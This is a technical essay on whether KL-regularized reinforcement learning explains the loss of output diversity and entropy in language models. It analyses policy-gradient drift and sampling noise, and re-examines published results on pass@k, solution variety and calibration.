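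Large language models can use every earlier token, so this limit doesn't apply to them, but they may still be unable to match the target. To reproduce it, a model must account at each token for how much that choice changes the chance of eventually passing, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple verifiers, no standard autoregressive model (one that writes token by token) can match the filtered distribution. These proofs show that a limited model class can cause excess narrowing in principle, but they don't measure how much it causes in practice.

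### Choosing between 1 and 2

GX-Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They prompted the model to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2 with equal probability, in a specified format. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. They trained the model for about 500 steps with several seeds, several values of β between 0.001 and 0.1, and the KL penalty in both directions.

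Since both answers earn the same reward, the target keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy at every β. If 60% of the model's valid answers are "1" before training, 60% should still be "1" afterwards. GX-Chen and colleagues measured the entropy of the choice between valid answers, which would stay at its initial value throughout training if the policy followed its target.

All but one of the ordinary runs, across the values of β and seeds, learned the format and collapsed onto one answer. Most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, which the starting model already gave more often.

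The size of the excess depends on how much more often. GX-Chen and colleagues say only that 1 was likelier, so the target's entropy has to remain a function of the initial share, s:

−s·log s − (1 − s)·log(1 − s)

If s is 0.6, the target's entropy over valid answers is 0.673 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693. It is 0.325 nats for s = 0.9 and 0.056 for s = 0.99. A run that ends by always answering 1 loses all of this entropy, beyond any loss the objective implies. This excess loss is large at s = 0.6 and hardly noticeable at s = 0.99. A few hundred samples from the starting model would be enough to tell which case applies.

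This doubt doesn't apply to the runs that ended on 2. When two answers earn the same reward, the target never favors the one the starting model found less likely, so these runs missed the target whatever s was. Runs with MARA, which gives good but rare outputs a higher reward, also suggest that s was not extreme. Many of them ended near an even split, which could only happen if the starting model produced enough 2s for training to reinforce.

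This qualifies the claim in the paper's title that KL-regularized reinforcement learning is *designed* to mode collapse. In this experiment, the policy that is optimal under the objective still gives both answers, unless the starting model had already nearly stopped giving one of them. The fall in entropy came from training.

### Updates that favor likely answers

One possible cause is the way policy gradients work. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyzes a softmax policy that follows the exact gradient of average reward. The policy has one adjustable score, or logit, for each output. Because an output affects the average reward in proportion to its probability, the gradient for its logit is its probability times its advantage, here meaning its reward minus the current average. The log ratio of two outputs' probabilities therefore changes at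 the rate

π(i)·(r(i) − m) − π(j)·(r(j) − m)

where m is the policy's mean reward. If two outputs earn the same above-average reward, the likelier one gets the larger update and pulls further ahead. The paper argues that the log ratio then grows linearly with training time, so that the ratio itself grows exponentially and collapse is inevitable.

The formula is right, but linear growth does not follow from it. For two correct answers under a pass-or-fail reward, both advantages are 1 minus the pass rate μ, so the rate is

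(π(i) − π(j))·(1 − μ)

This slows down as the policy improves, and it is zero if every output passes, however unequal the answers are. The claim also fails when rewards are unequal, because the advantage of the best output shrinks toward zero as the policy concentrates on it.

How far the drift goes can be worked out for two correct answers and one wrong one. Let x be the share of correct answers that are the likelier one. The formula above, with π(i) = μx and π(j) = μ(1 − x), gives the growth rate of the log ratio as μ(1 − μ)(2x − 1). The log-odds of passing grow at the rate μ(1 − μ)(1 + x² + (1 − x)²). Dividing one by the other removes μ, and integrating shows that, with u = 2x − 1,

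odds of passing = constant × u³/(1 − u²)²

The table applies this to a policy that starts with a pass rate of 50% and a 60/40 split between the correct answers.

| Pass rate | Share of the likelier correct answer | Entropy over correct answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 99% | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 99.9% | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 99.99% | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Exact gradients without a penalty therefore narrow the policy more than filtering would, since the filtered distribution would keep the share at 0.60. The loss is gradual, though, and a policy that stops improving at a pass rate of 99% still gives the less likely answer about one time in six.

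*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives an equation for the log ratio that does not carry over to a run with a KL penalty, because the penalty changes the objective and the proof has no term for it. The paper nevertheless states that the equation applies even with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, as long as training still maximizes expected return.

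With a penalty, there is also a pull back toward the reference proportions. Let L be the log-odds of the likelier correct answer among correct answers, and L₀ its value under the reference policy. Once nearly all outputs pass, differentiating the penalty gives a pull on L of

2x(1 − x)·β·(L − L₀)

At first the policy equals the reference and the pull is zero, so training drifts as it would without a penalty. At β = 0.01, the pull balances the drift when the policy in the table fails about once in 200 attempts. By then the share has risen to about 0.86, and it slowly returns to 0.60 afterwards.

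A collapsed policy can look permanent because the factor x(1 − x) gives an answer that the policy almost never produces almost no effect on the objective's gradient. If the share reached 0.999, L would move back at a rate of about 0.00013 at β = 0.01, nearly 400 times slower than its initial drift away from the reference. The same kind of slow recovery seems to have trapped Dymetman's policies. Large models usually train with optimizers that rescale their updates, so these rates illustrate the mechanism but can't be converted into training steps.

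The paper also tests its argument by training a policy with GRPO and an entropy bonus in a grid with two equally rewarded outcomes, A reachable by 35 paths and B by 7. If the bonus covers whole paths, the best policy makes all 42 successful paths equally likely, so A should get 83% of the successes. In training, A got nearly all of them, which put the entropy over outcomes about 0.45 nats below that of the best policy.

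The language-model results in the same paper are harder to interpret. On three puzzle tasks with complete lists of valid answers, Gemma-3 4B trained by GRPO with a KL penalty recovered 16%, 32% and 9.5% of those answers. The paper's own method, which divides each reward by the estimated frequency of its outcome, recovered 44%, 90% and 61%. But that method's target gives every correct answer equal probability, while GRPO's target depends on how evenly the starting model spread its answers. The better coverage therefore doesn't show that GRPO missed its own target.

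### Sampling noise

In the equations above, which use exact gradients, whichever correct answer starts out more likely stays more likely, so they can't explain the runs in the 1-or-2 task that ended on 2. Actual training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, and chance can make either answer more likely.

The analysis by Dang and colleagues includes this noise. In REINFORCE, a correct output raises its own logit each time the policy samples it, at the expense of the others. Take a policy that always passes and gives one answer with probability x and another with probability 1 − x. If η is the step size, sampling the first answer raises L by 2η(1 − x), and sampling the second lowers it by 2ηx. The average change is

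x·2η(1 − x) − (1 − x)·2ηx = 0

so the expected update favors neither answer. But the variance of the change is 4η²x(1 − x), which is greatest at an even split and almost zero when one answer dominates. The policy therefore wanders quickly while both answers are common, slows down as one becomes rare, and spends most of its time close to giving a single answer.

Dang and colleagues' proof that collapse is certain without a penalty contains a step that doesn't hold. The step requires the ratio of the rarer answer's probability to the more common answer's to fall on average at every update. But with two equally likely correct answers and almost no failures, an update multiplies this ratio by e^η or e^(−η) with equal chances. The average of those two factors is slightly above 1, so the ratio rises on average. The policy still tends to linger near a single answer, but the proof does not establish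 that collapse is certain and permanent.

That theorem assumes no KL penalty. With the penalty, the result for REINFORCE is that good actions keep their proportions from the reference policy. This holds only if training converges, and noise may prevent convergence when the step size is fixed. The result also doesn't cover GRPO.

Combining the noise with the pull from the penalty shows what happens instead. Each update moves L back by an average of 2ηβx(1 − x)(L − L₀) and adds noise with variance 4η²x(1 − x). For small steps, the long-run distribution of a random walk is proportional to 1/variance times the exponential of the integral of 2 × drift/variance. The factors of x(1 − x) cancel inside the integral, which leaves

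density of L ∝ exp(−β(L − L₀)²/(2η)) / (x(1 − x))

The exponential is a bell curve centered on the target, with variance η/β. The denominator adds weight near x = 0 and x = 1, where the policy tends to stay longer. The balance between these two effects depends only on η/β. If η/β is 0.01, L stays within a few tenths of L₀, so the policy follows its target closely. If η/β is 10, the most likely values of L are about 10 above and 10 below L₀, where the policy gives one answer more than 99.98% of the time. With a 60/40 reference split, the policy would then spend about 69% of a very long run near one answer and 31% near the other.

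This fits the 1-or-2 task, where most runs collapsed onto the more likely answer and some onto the other. It also means lowering β can cause collapse even when the target hardly changes, because a lower β weakens the only force that opposes the noise.

A simpler simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues also fits this. They trained a softmax policy over 100 tokens, starting from a uniform distribution, with batches of 32 samples and equal rewards for all correct tokens. In one example, the reference policy made one group of correct tokens 15 times as likely as another, and the trained policy kept that ratio, as the target does. At β = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the target is practically the filtered distribution, so its peaks should have the same height at all three values. In the plots, the trained policy's highest peak is roughly 0.2 at β = 0.01 but above 0.6 at the two smaller values. Trained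 policies can therefore match their targets at one β and collapse at another where the target is almost identical.

GRPO has a different noise pattern from REINFORCE. When every output in a group passes, subtracting the group average cancels the rewards, and only the penalty affects the update. Noise from the reward then stops once failures become rare, and the split between correct answers, which chance and drift have set by that point, nearly stops changing. If so, excess narrowing should build up mainly while a model is still learning to pass, and would have longer to do so on prompts the model learns slowly.

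## How much of the narrowing measured in large language models does the target explain?

Large language models have too many possible outputs to list, and published runs rarely report everything needed to compute the target's entropy. But for a pass-or-fail reward, at every β, the target keeps correct outputs in their original proportions and its pass@k is never below the reference policy's. Checking a trained model for either property can therefore reveal more narrowing than the target implies, even when β and the reward scale are unknown. Runs with no KL penalty have no unique target, so the natural comparison is the filtered distribution, which also has both properties.

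### Variety among correct solutions

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this variety with ModeBench, a set of problems that each have many correct solutions. In five domains, including graph coloring, algebra and Python programming, the verifier reports whether an output is correct and which solution it contains. Rewording a solution therefore doesn't count as variety. Their measure is the chance that two correct outputs to the same problem contain different solutions. The target leaves this chance unchanged.

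Qwen2.5-3B was trained with three algorithms in each of the five domains, using five random seeds, and tested on held-out problems. The average chance that two solutions to the same problem differ fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and domain. But the average covers only problems with enough correct outputs, and training changes which problems qualify. A newly solved problem with one dominant solution would lower the average even if the other problems lost no variety.

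That doubt doesn't apply to a count from the Python domain. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the count was as low as 22. Under the target, every correct solution is at least as likely as before training, so the expected count cannot fall if the number of samples stays the same. The target therefore explains none of the drop of up to 51 problems.

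The conclusion also holds for held-out problems, although the objective defines no target for them. A held-out problem's correct solutions would keep their proportions if training had no effect on it, and the target would also preserve those proportions if training acted as though the problem were in the training set.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also varied β for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. A larger β preserved more variety among correct solutions but lowered pass@8. The target predicts that β has no effect on this kind of variety, so the runs with small β must have strayed further from their targets. This fits the explanation from the 1-or-2 task, in which a weak penalty does too little to counter sampling noise.

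The paper's method, Re:Max, stores one example of each correct solution found in training and trains on all of them equally. On the small model, its pass@8 was 90% higher than Dr. GRPO's, and its effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as large. Re:Max has a different target, which favors equal probabilities for the stored solutions, but the result shows that higher accuracy did not require losing those solutions.

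Seven frontier models also produced little variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 1,024 outputs from GPT-5.6 Sol on 128 graph-coloring problems. All were correct, but 95.1% of pairs of outputs for the same problem gave the same coloring. Without samples from the model before reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether training narrowed its outputs or kept an existing imbalance.

### Strategies and sudden drops in accuracy

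In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue that RLVR concentrates a model on one strategy per problem until its accuracy suddenly drops. They define a strategy as a group of outputs that training updates tend to reinforce or suppress together. In their experiments, accuracy on AIME26, a set of competition mathematics problems, collapsed late in training under GRPO and two related algorithms. It also collapsed under GRPO with a KL penalty.

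In a similar case reported in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 training steps. Its outputs had grown until they hit the token limit. The target cannot explain such drops, because the target's pass rate is never below the reference policy's.

Huang, Xu and Li also prove that a KL penalty cannot always prevent concentration. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the next one's by a large enough multiple of β, the optimal policy gives the best strategy nearly all the probability. But the theorem treats each strategy as a single action with a fixed reward. In the objective over whole outputs, a strategy includes both correct and incorrect outputs, and the target can drop the incorrect ones.

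Suppose the reward is pass-or-fail and the reference policy uses two strategies equally often, where one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. As β goes to 0, the target uses them in the ratio 6 to 5. If each strategy instead earned its success rate as a fixed reward, the better one would be about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. So the theorem doesn't show that the target for a pass-or-fail reward uses only one strategy.

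Losing strategies also removes very little entropy. Huang, Xu and Li use four methods per problem as a cautious estimate for the MATH dataset. Going from four equally likely methods to one removes log 4, or 1.39 nats. A 1,000-token answer at 0.3 nats per token has 300 nats of entropy, so a model could lose all but one of its strategies while its entropy barely changed.

### Pass@k on training and held-out problems

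Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k, the number of attempts, rose to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128.

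A network could match its target on every training prompt and still lose pass@k on held-out problems like these, because it uses the same weights for both. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) examines how the pass@k gap varies across test sets at different distances from the training data, and suggests that RLVR may overfit models to known solution paths.

On training prompts, the target cannot cause any such loss. Yue and colleagues trained models without a KL penalty on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, another mathematics benchmark. Pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell as training went on. If pass@256 also fell on the training problems, the target could not explain the drop at any value of β.

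The pass@k guarantee assumes direct sampling, but the evaluation used a temperature of 0.6 and cut off unlikely tokens. This makes no difference for the filtered distribution, which gives zero probability to any token after which success is impossible. Everything it generates is therefore correct at any temperature, and its pass@k is 100% on every problem the original model can solve. At larger β, a low temperature could in principle break the guarantee, because a token that improves the chance of success at temperature 1 might reduce it at 0.6.

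The trained policies were also much less accurate than the filtered distribution. For six algorithms, Yue and colleagues calculated how far the trained model's pass@1 was below the original model's pass@256. On test problems from the same source as the training problems, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points. For the filtered distribution, the gap would be zero or negative.

It is fairer to compare the trained policy with the target that matches it in pass rate. If we treat the training set as a single prompt, the rise in pass rate from 26.1% to 42.5% corresponds to β ≈ 1.35. If right and wrong outputs are equally varied, that target gains 0.11 nats of entropy. So the target need not imply any narrowing at this stage of training.

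The low accuracy is partly due to sampling. These runs sample 8 outputs per prompt, so a problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts gets no correct output 92% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that sharpening can also make some of the original model's rare solutions disappear.

Yue and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. The target at that β is almost exactly the filtered distribution, so it doesn't predict this loss either. In another test, they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the original model's, so lower entropy was only part of the problem. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities but may not bring back solutions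 that training has made extremely rare.

### Several ways of training toward one target

Kruszewski and colleagues came close to a controlled test by training toward the filtered distribution with several different losses. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They used about 10,000 problems, with 200 held out for testing.

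Their method, α-DPG, samples an output and gives it the reward

(filtered probability / current probability)^(1−α) − 1

up to a maximum of 10. An incorrect output has a filtered probability of zero, so its reward is −1. When α is close to 1, the exponent is close to 0 and all correct outputs earn nearly the same reward, as in ordinary RLVR. With a lower α, a correct output earns more if the current policy makes it rarer than the filtered distribution does.

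At α = 0.999, the results resembled those of GRPO without a KL penalty. Many problems became easy, but the model could no longer solve some others in 256 attempts. At α = 0.25, pass@256 was the highest of any method, and only three problems became unsolvable, though pass@1 was lower. All the α-DPG runs had the same target, so the target cannot explain the difference in coverage. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the divergence that training minimizes. However, they did not compare policies at equal pass rates, and a policy that has learned less often keeps more of its diversity.

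The same doubt applies to their run of GRPO with β = 0.1, which also made only three problems unsolvable. At that β, the target multiplies the odds of passing by about 22,000, so it would pass at least 80% of the time on any problem that the original model solves at least once in 5,500 attempts. Hard problems remained solvable after training, but many did not become easy, so the trained model fell far short of the target. At least part of the variety it kept must therefore come from incomplete training.

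For one problem, GRPO without a penalty produced 16 identical proofs. This suggests that the policy gives that proof a probability of at least 0.83, since 0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05. The filtered distribution would be just as concentrated if that proof already made up 83% of the original model's correct outputs, so the result need not be excess narrowing. Checking this requires only the proof's probability under the original model and that model's pass rate on the problem.

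### Falls in entropy per token

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in training and that performance levels off as entropy runs out. According to a summary on Leon Ericsson's blog (2025), they trained 11 models without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

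Suppose a model's entropy starts at 0.3 nats per token and its answers stay 1,000 tokens long. A 73% fall then reduces its entropy from 300 to 81 nats per answer, a loss of 219 nats. If right and wrong outputs are equally varied, the filtered distribution accounts for at most 0.69 nats of that loss.

It could account for more if wrong outputs are more varied than right ones. The difference required does not depend on the assumed 0.3 nats or 1,000 tokens. Ignoring h(p), which is tiny here, the reference entropy is pH₁ + (1 − p)H₀ and the filtered distribution's is H₁. For H₁ to be 27% of the reference entropy,

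H₀/H₁ = (1 − 0.27p) / (0.27(1 − p))

This ratio is 4.0 at a pass rate of 10% and 6.4 at 50%, and it is never below 3.7. The minimum of 3.7 also applies to entropy per token, so wrong answers would have to be several times less predictable at each token, not just longer. Measuring the original model's surprisal on its right and wrong answers would show whether they are.

Working per token also avoids converting to nats per answer, which requires an average pooled over the tokens of all answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) instead averages within each answer first.

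The target probably implies some of the early drop in entropy. Cui and colleagues find that more probable tokens tend to have higher advantages. A similar correlation over whole outputs at the start of training would make the target narrower than the reference. The later slide toward zero is harder to attribute to the target, because the filtered distribution has H₁ nats of entropy however long training lasts.

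Their second set of runs suggests that most of the loss was avoidable. *KL-Cov* applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a training library's documentation for the method, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than 10 times as high as ordinary GRPO did. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 40.6% with KL-Cov and 38.6% with GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 52.2% and 45.8% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

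But low entropy does not always go with low accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared several algorithms and found that their ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. One algorithm drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best algorithm. Taricco's (2026) review, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, makes the related point that high token entropy need not mean useful variety in reasoning.

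Entropy also depends on settings that don't appear in the formula for the target. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three: the clipping threshold, training on outputs from older versions of the policy, and the diversity of the training data. Clipping limits how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on random rewards. If the reward is unrelated to the output, every output has the same expected reward, so the target is the reference policy for any β above zero. The target therefore explains none of the entropy change during training, which depended on the clipping thresholds.

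### Three runs with the same target

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both β and the reward scale for three Dr. GRPO configurations used to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers was 5,000, 2,000 or 200 times β, depending on the configuration.

All three targets are practically identical to the filtered distribution, with the same entropy and pass rate. But accuracy leveled off earlier in training when the ratio was larger, and smaller ratios gave lower final accuracy. These differences must come from how training approached the target. A larger reward gap also gives the reward more weight in each update, so it may act partly like a higher learning rate.

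In a separate experiment, they added an entropy bonus of weight 0.01 for the first 500 steps and then removed it. The bonus raised entropy, but after its removal the runs returned toward the baseline and ended no more accurate, as expected, since removing it restored the original objective. Their own method reduces the reward for each correct output as a problem becomes easier for the model. It often lowered entropy while raising accuracy, so a fall in entropy alone does not show that training has gone wrong. Expressing the excess in nats would also require the starting model's H₁ and the trained model's entropy per output.

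### A worked comparison

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report enough figures in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* for a rough comparison in nats. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested its calibration on AIME24, another set of competition problems. The model's average confidence in its outputs rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error, a measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

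The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Confidence is the geometric mean of an output's token probabilities. The paper's formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, but a long solution would hardly have an 88% chance of recurring word for word.
- Outputs have 1,000 tokens before and after training.
- All the figures describe the same outputs, and the problems behave like a single prompt.
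- Training affects these held-out problems as if they were training problems.
- Either there was no KL penalty or β was small, so the filtered distribution is the right comparison.

The average surprisal per token is then minus the log of confidence. With a small correction for the variance, this average falls from 0.132 to 0.021 nats. The entropy of a 1,000-token output therefore falls from 132 to 21 nats, a loss of 111 nats.

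The published figures also give a lower bound on the starting pass rate. Positive calibration error averages the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, counting only groups of outputs where it does. This error, 0.312, is therefore at least the average confidence, 0.88, minus the accuracy, so the starting pass rate was at least 0.88 − 0.312, or about 0.57.

Now keep only the accepted outputs, a fraction p of the total. This raises average confidence by

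(correlation between confidence and passing) × (standard deviation of confidence) × √((1 − p)/p)

The standard deviation is 0.077, so at p = 0.57 the rise is at most 0.067. The filtered distribution's entropy, H₁, is the mean surprisal of the accepted outputs plus log p. The table shows the result for three correlations, with entropies in nats.

| Correlation | Confidence of accepted outputs | Target's entropy | Implied narrowing | Excess narrowing |
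|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.880 | 131 | 0.6 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 0.900 | 108 | 24 | 87 |
| 1 | 0.947 | 54 | 78 | 33 |

Even if confidence separated right from wrong outputs perfectly, the target would account for only 78 of the 111 nats lost. Ma and colleagues find that models often give wrong answers high confidence, so the true correlation between confidence and correctness is probably well below 1. At a correlation of 0.3, the target accounts for about a fifth of the loss. A higher pass rate would lower these shares.

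The weakest assumption is that the problems can be treated as a single prompt. On a hard problem, the few correct outputs could have much higher confidence than the rest, and filtering would then raise average confidence by more than the formula allows. Knowing the correlation and pass rate for each problem would remove this uncertainty.

Ma and colleagues blame the objective for the overconfidence. They state that, without an entropy term, any policy that maximizes accuracy always produces a single output. But a policy can maximize accuracy without doing so, and their proof shows only that a single-output policy can reach the maximum.

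### Does the KL penalty keep RLHF models varied?

In RLHF, the target itself can be less diverse than the reference policy among good outputs, so a loss of diversity is not necessarily more than the target implies. d'Aliberti and colleagues cite *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) for the finding that RLHF can reduce diversity. Varying β would help to show whether the target implies such a loss. As β becomes very large, the target approaches the reference policy, so if diversity stays below the reference level, training has not reached the target.

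A 2023 post from the company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, argues that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy close to the base model's. It compares OpenAI models on prompts such as a request for a random integer between 0 and 100. On one prompt, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples without RLHF, strongly favored 97. The RLHF model, text-davinci-003, did not, and on some prompts it had more entropy than a base model.

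The entropy identity shows why the argument fails in general, since a small divergence does not guarantee a small change in mean surprisal. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer probability 0.99 and spreads the other 0.01 evenly over e⁵⁰⁰ long texts. A policy that always gives the first answer has a divergence of only 0.01 nats but loses 5.06 nats of entropy.

The gap can be larger at the divergences typical of RLHF. For example, with a Gaussian reward, a divergence of 10 nats and a surprisal with a standard deviation of 30 nats, the target loses 50 nats of entropy if the correlation between reward and surprisal is −0.3, and gains 30 nats if it is 0.3.

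A footnote in the post sketches a proof that the divergence limits the change in entropy, with a warning that the constants may be too large to matter. The proof appears to assume that the slope of x·log x is between 0 and 1, but the slope is log x + 1, which falls without limit as x approaches 0. A valid bound exists for a finite number of outputs, but it grows with the log of that number. For outputs of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the log is about 5,800 nats, which makes the bound too loose to be useful in practice.

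The measurements also cover only the next token. One reader replied that a model's stories could all end in a wedding party while its entropy at each token stayed normal. And if the reward model scores every integer equally, the target keeps the reference policy's proportions among them at any β. Equal rewards would then explain the absence of collapse on these prompts, and the same model could still lose much of its variety on prompts where the reward model prefers one answer.
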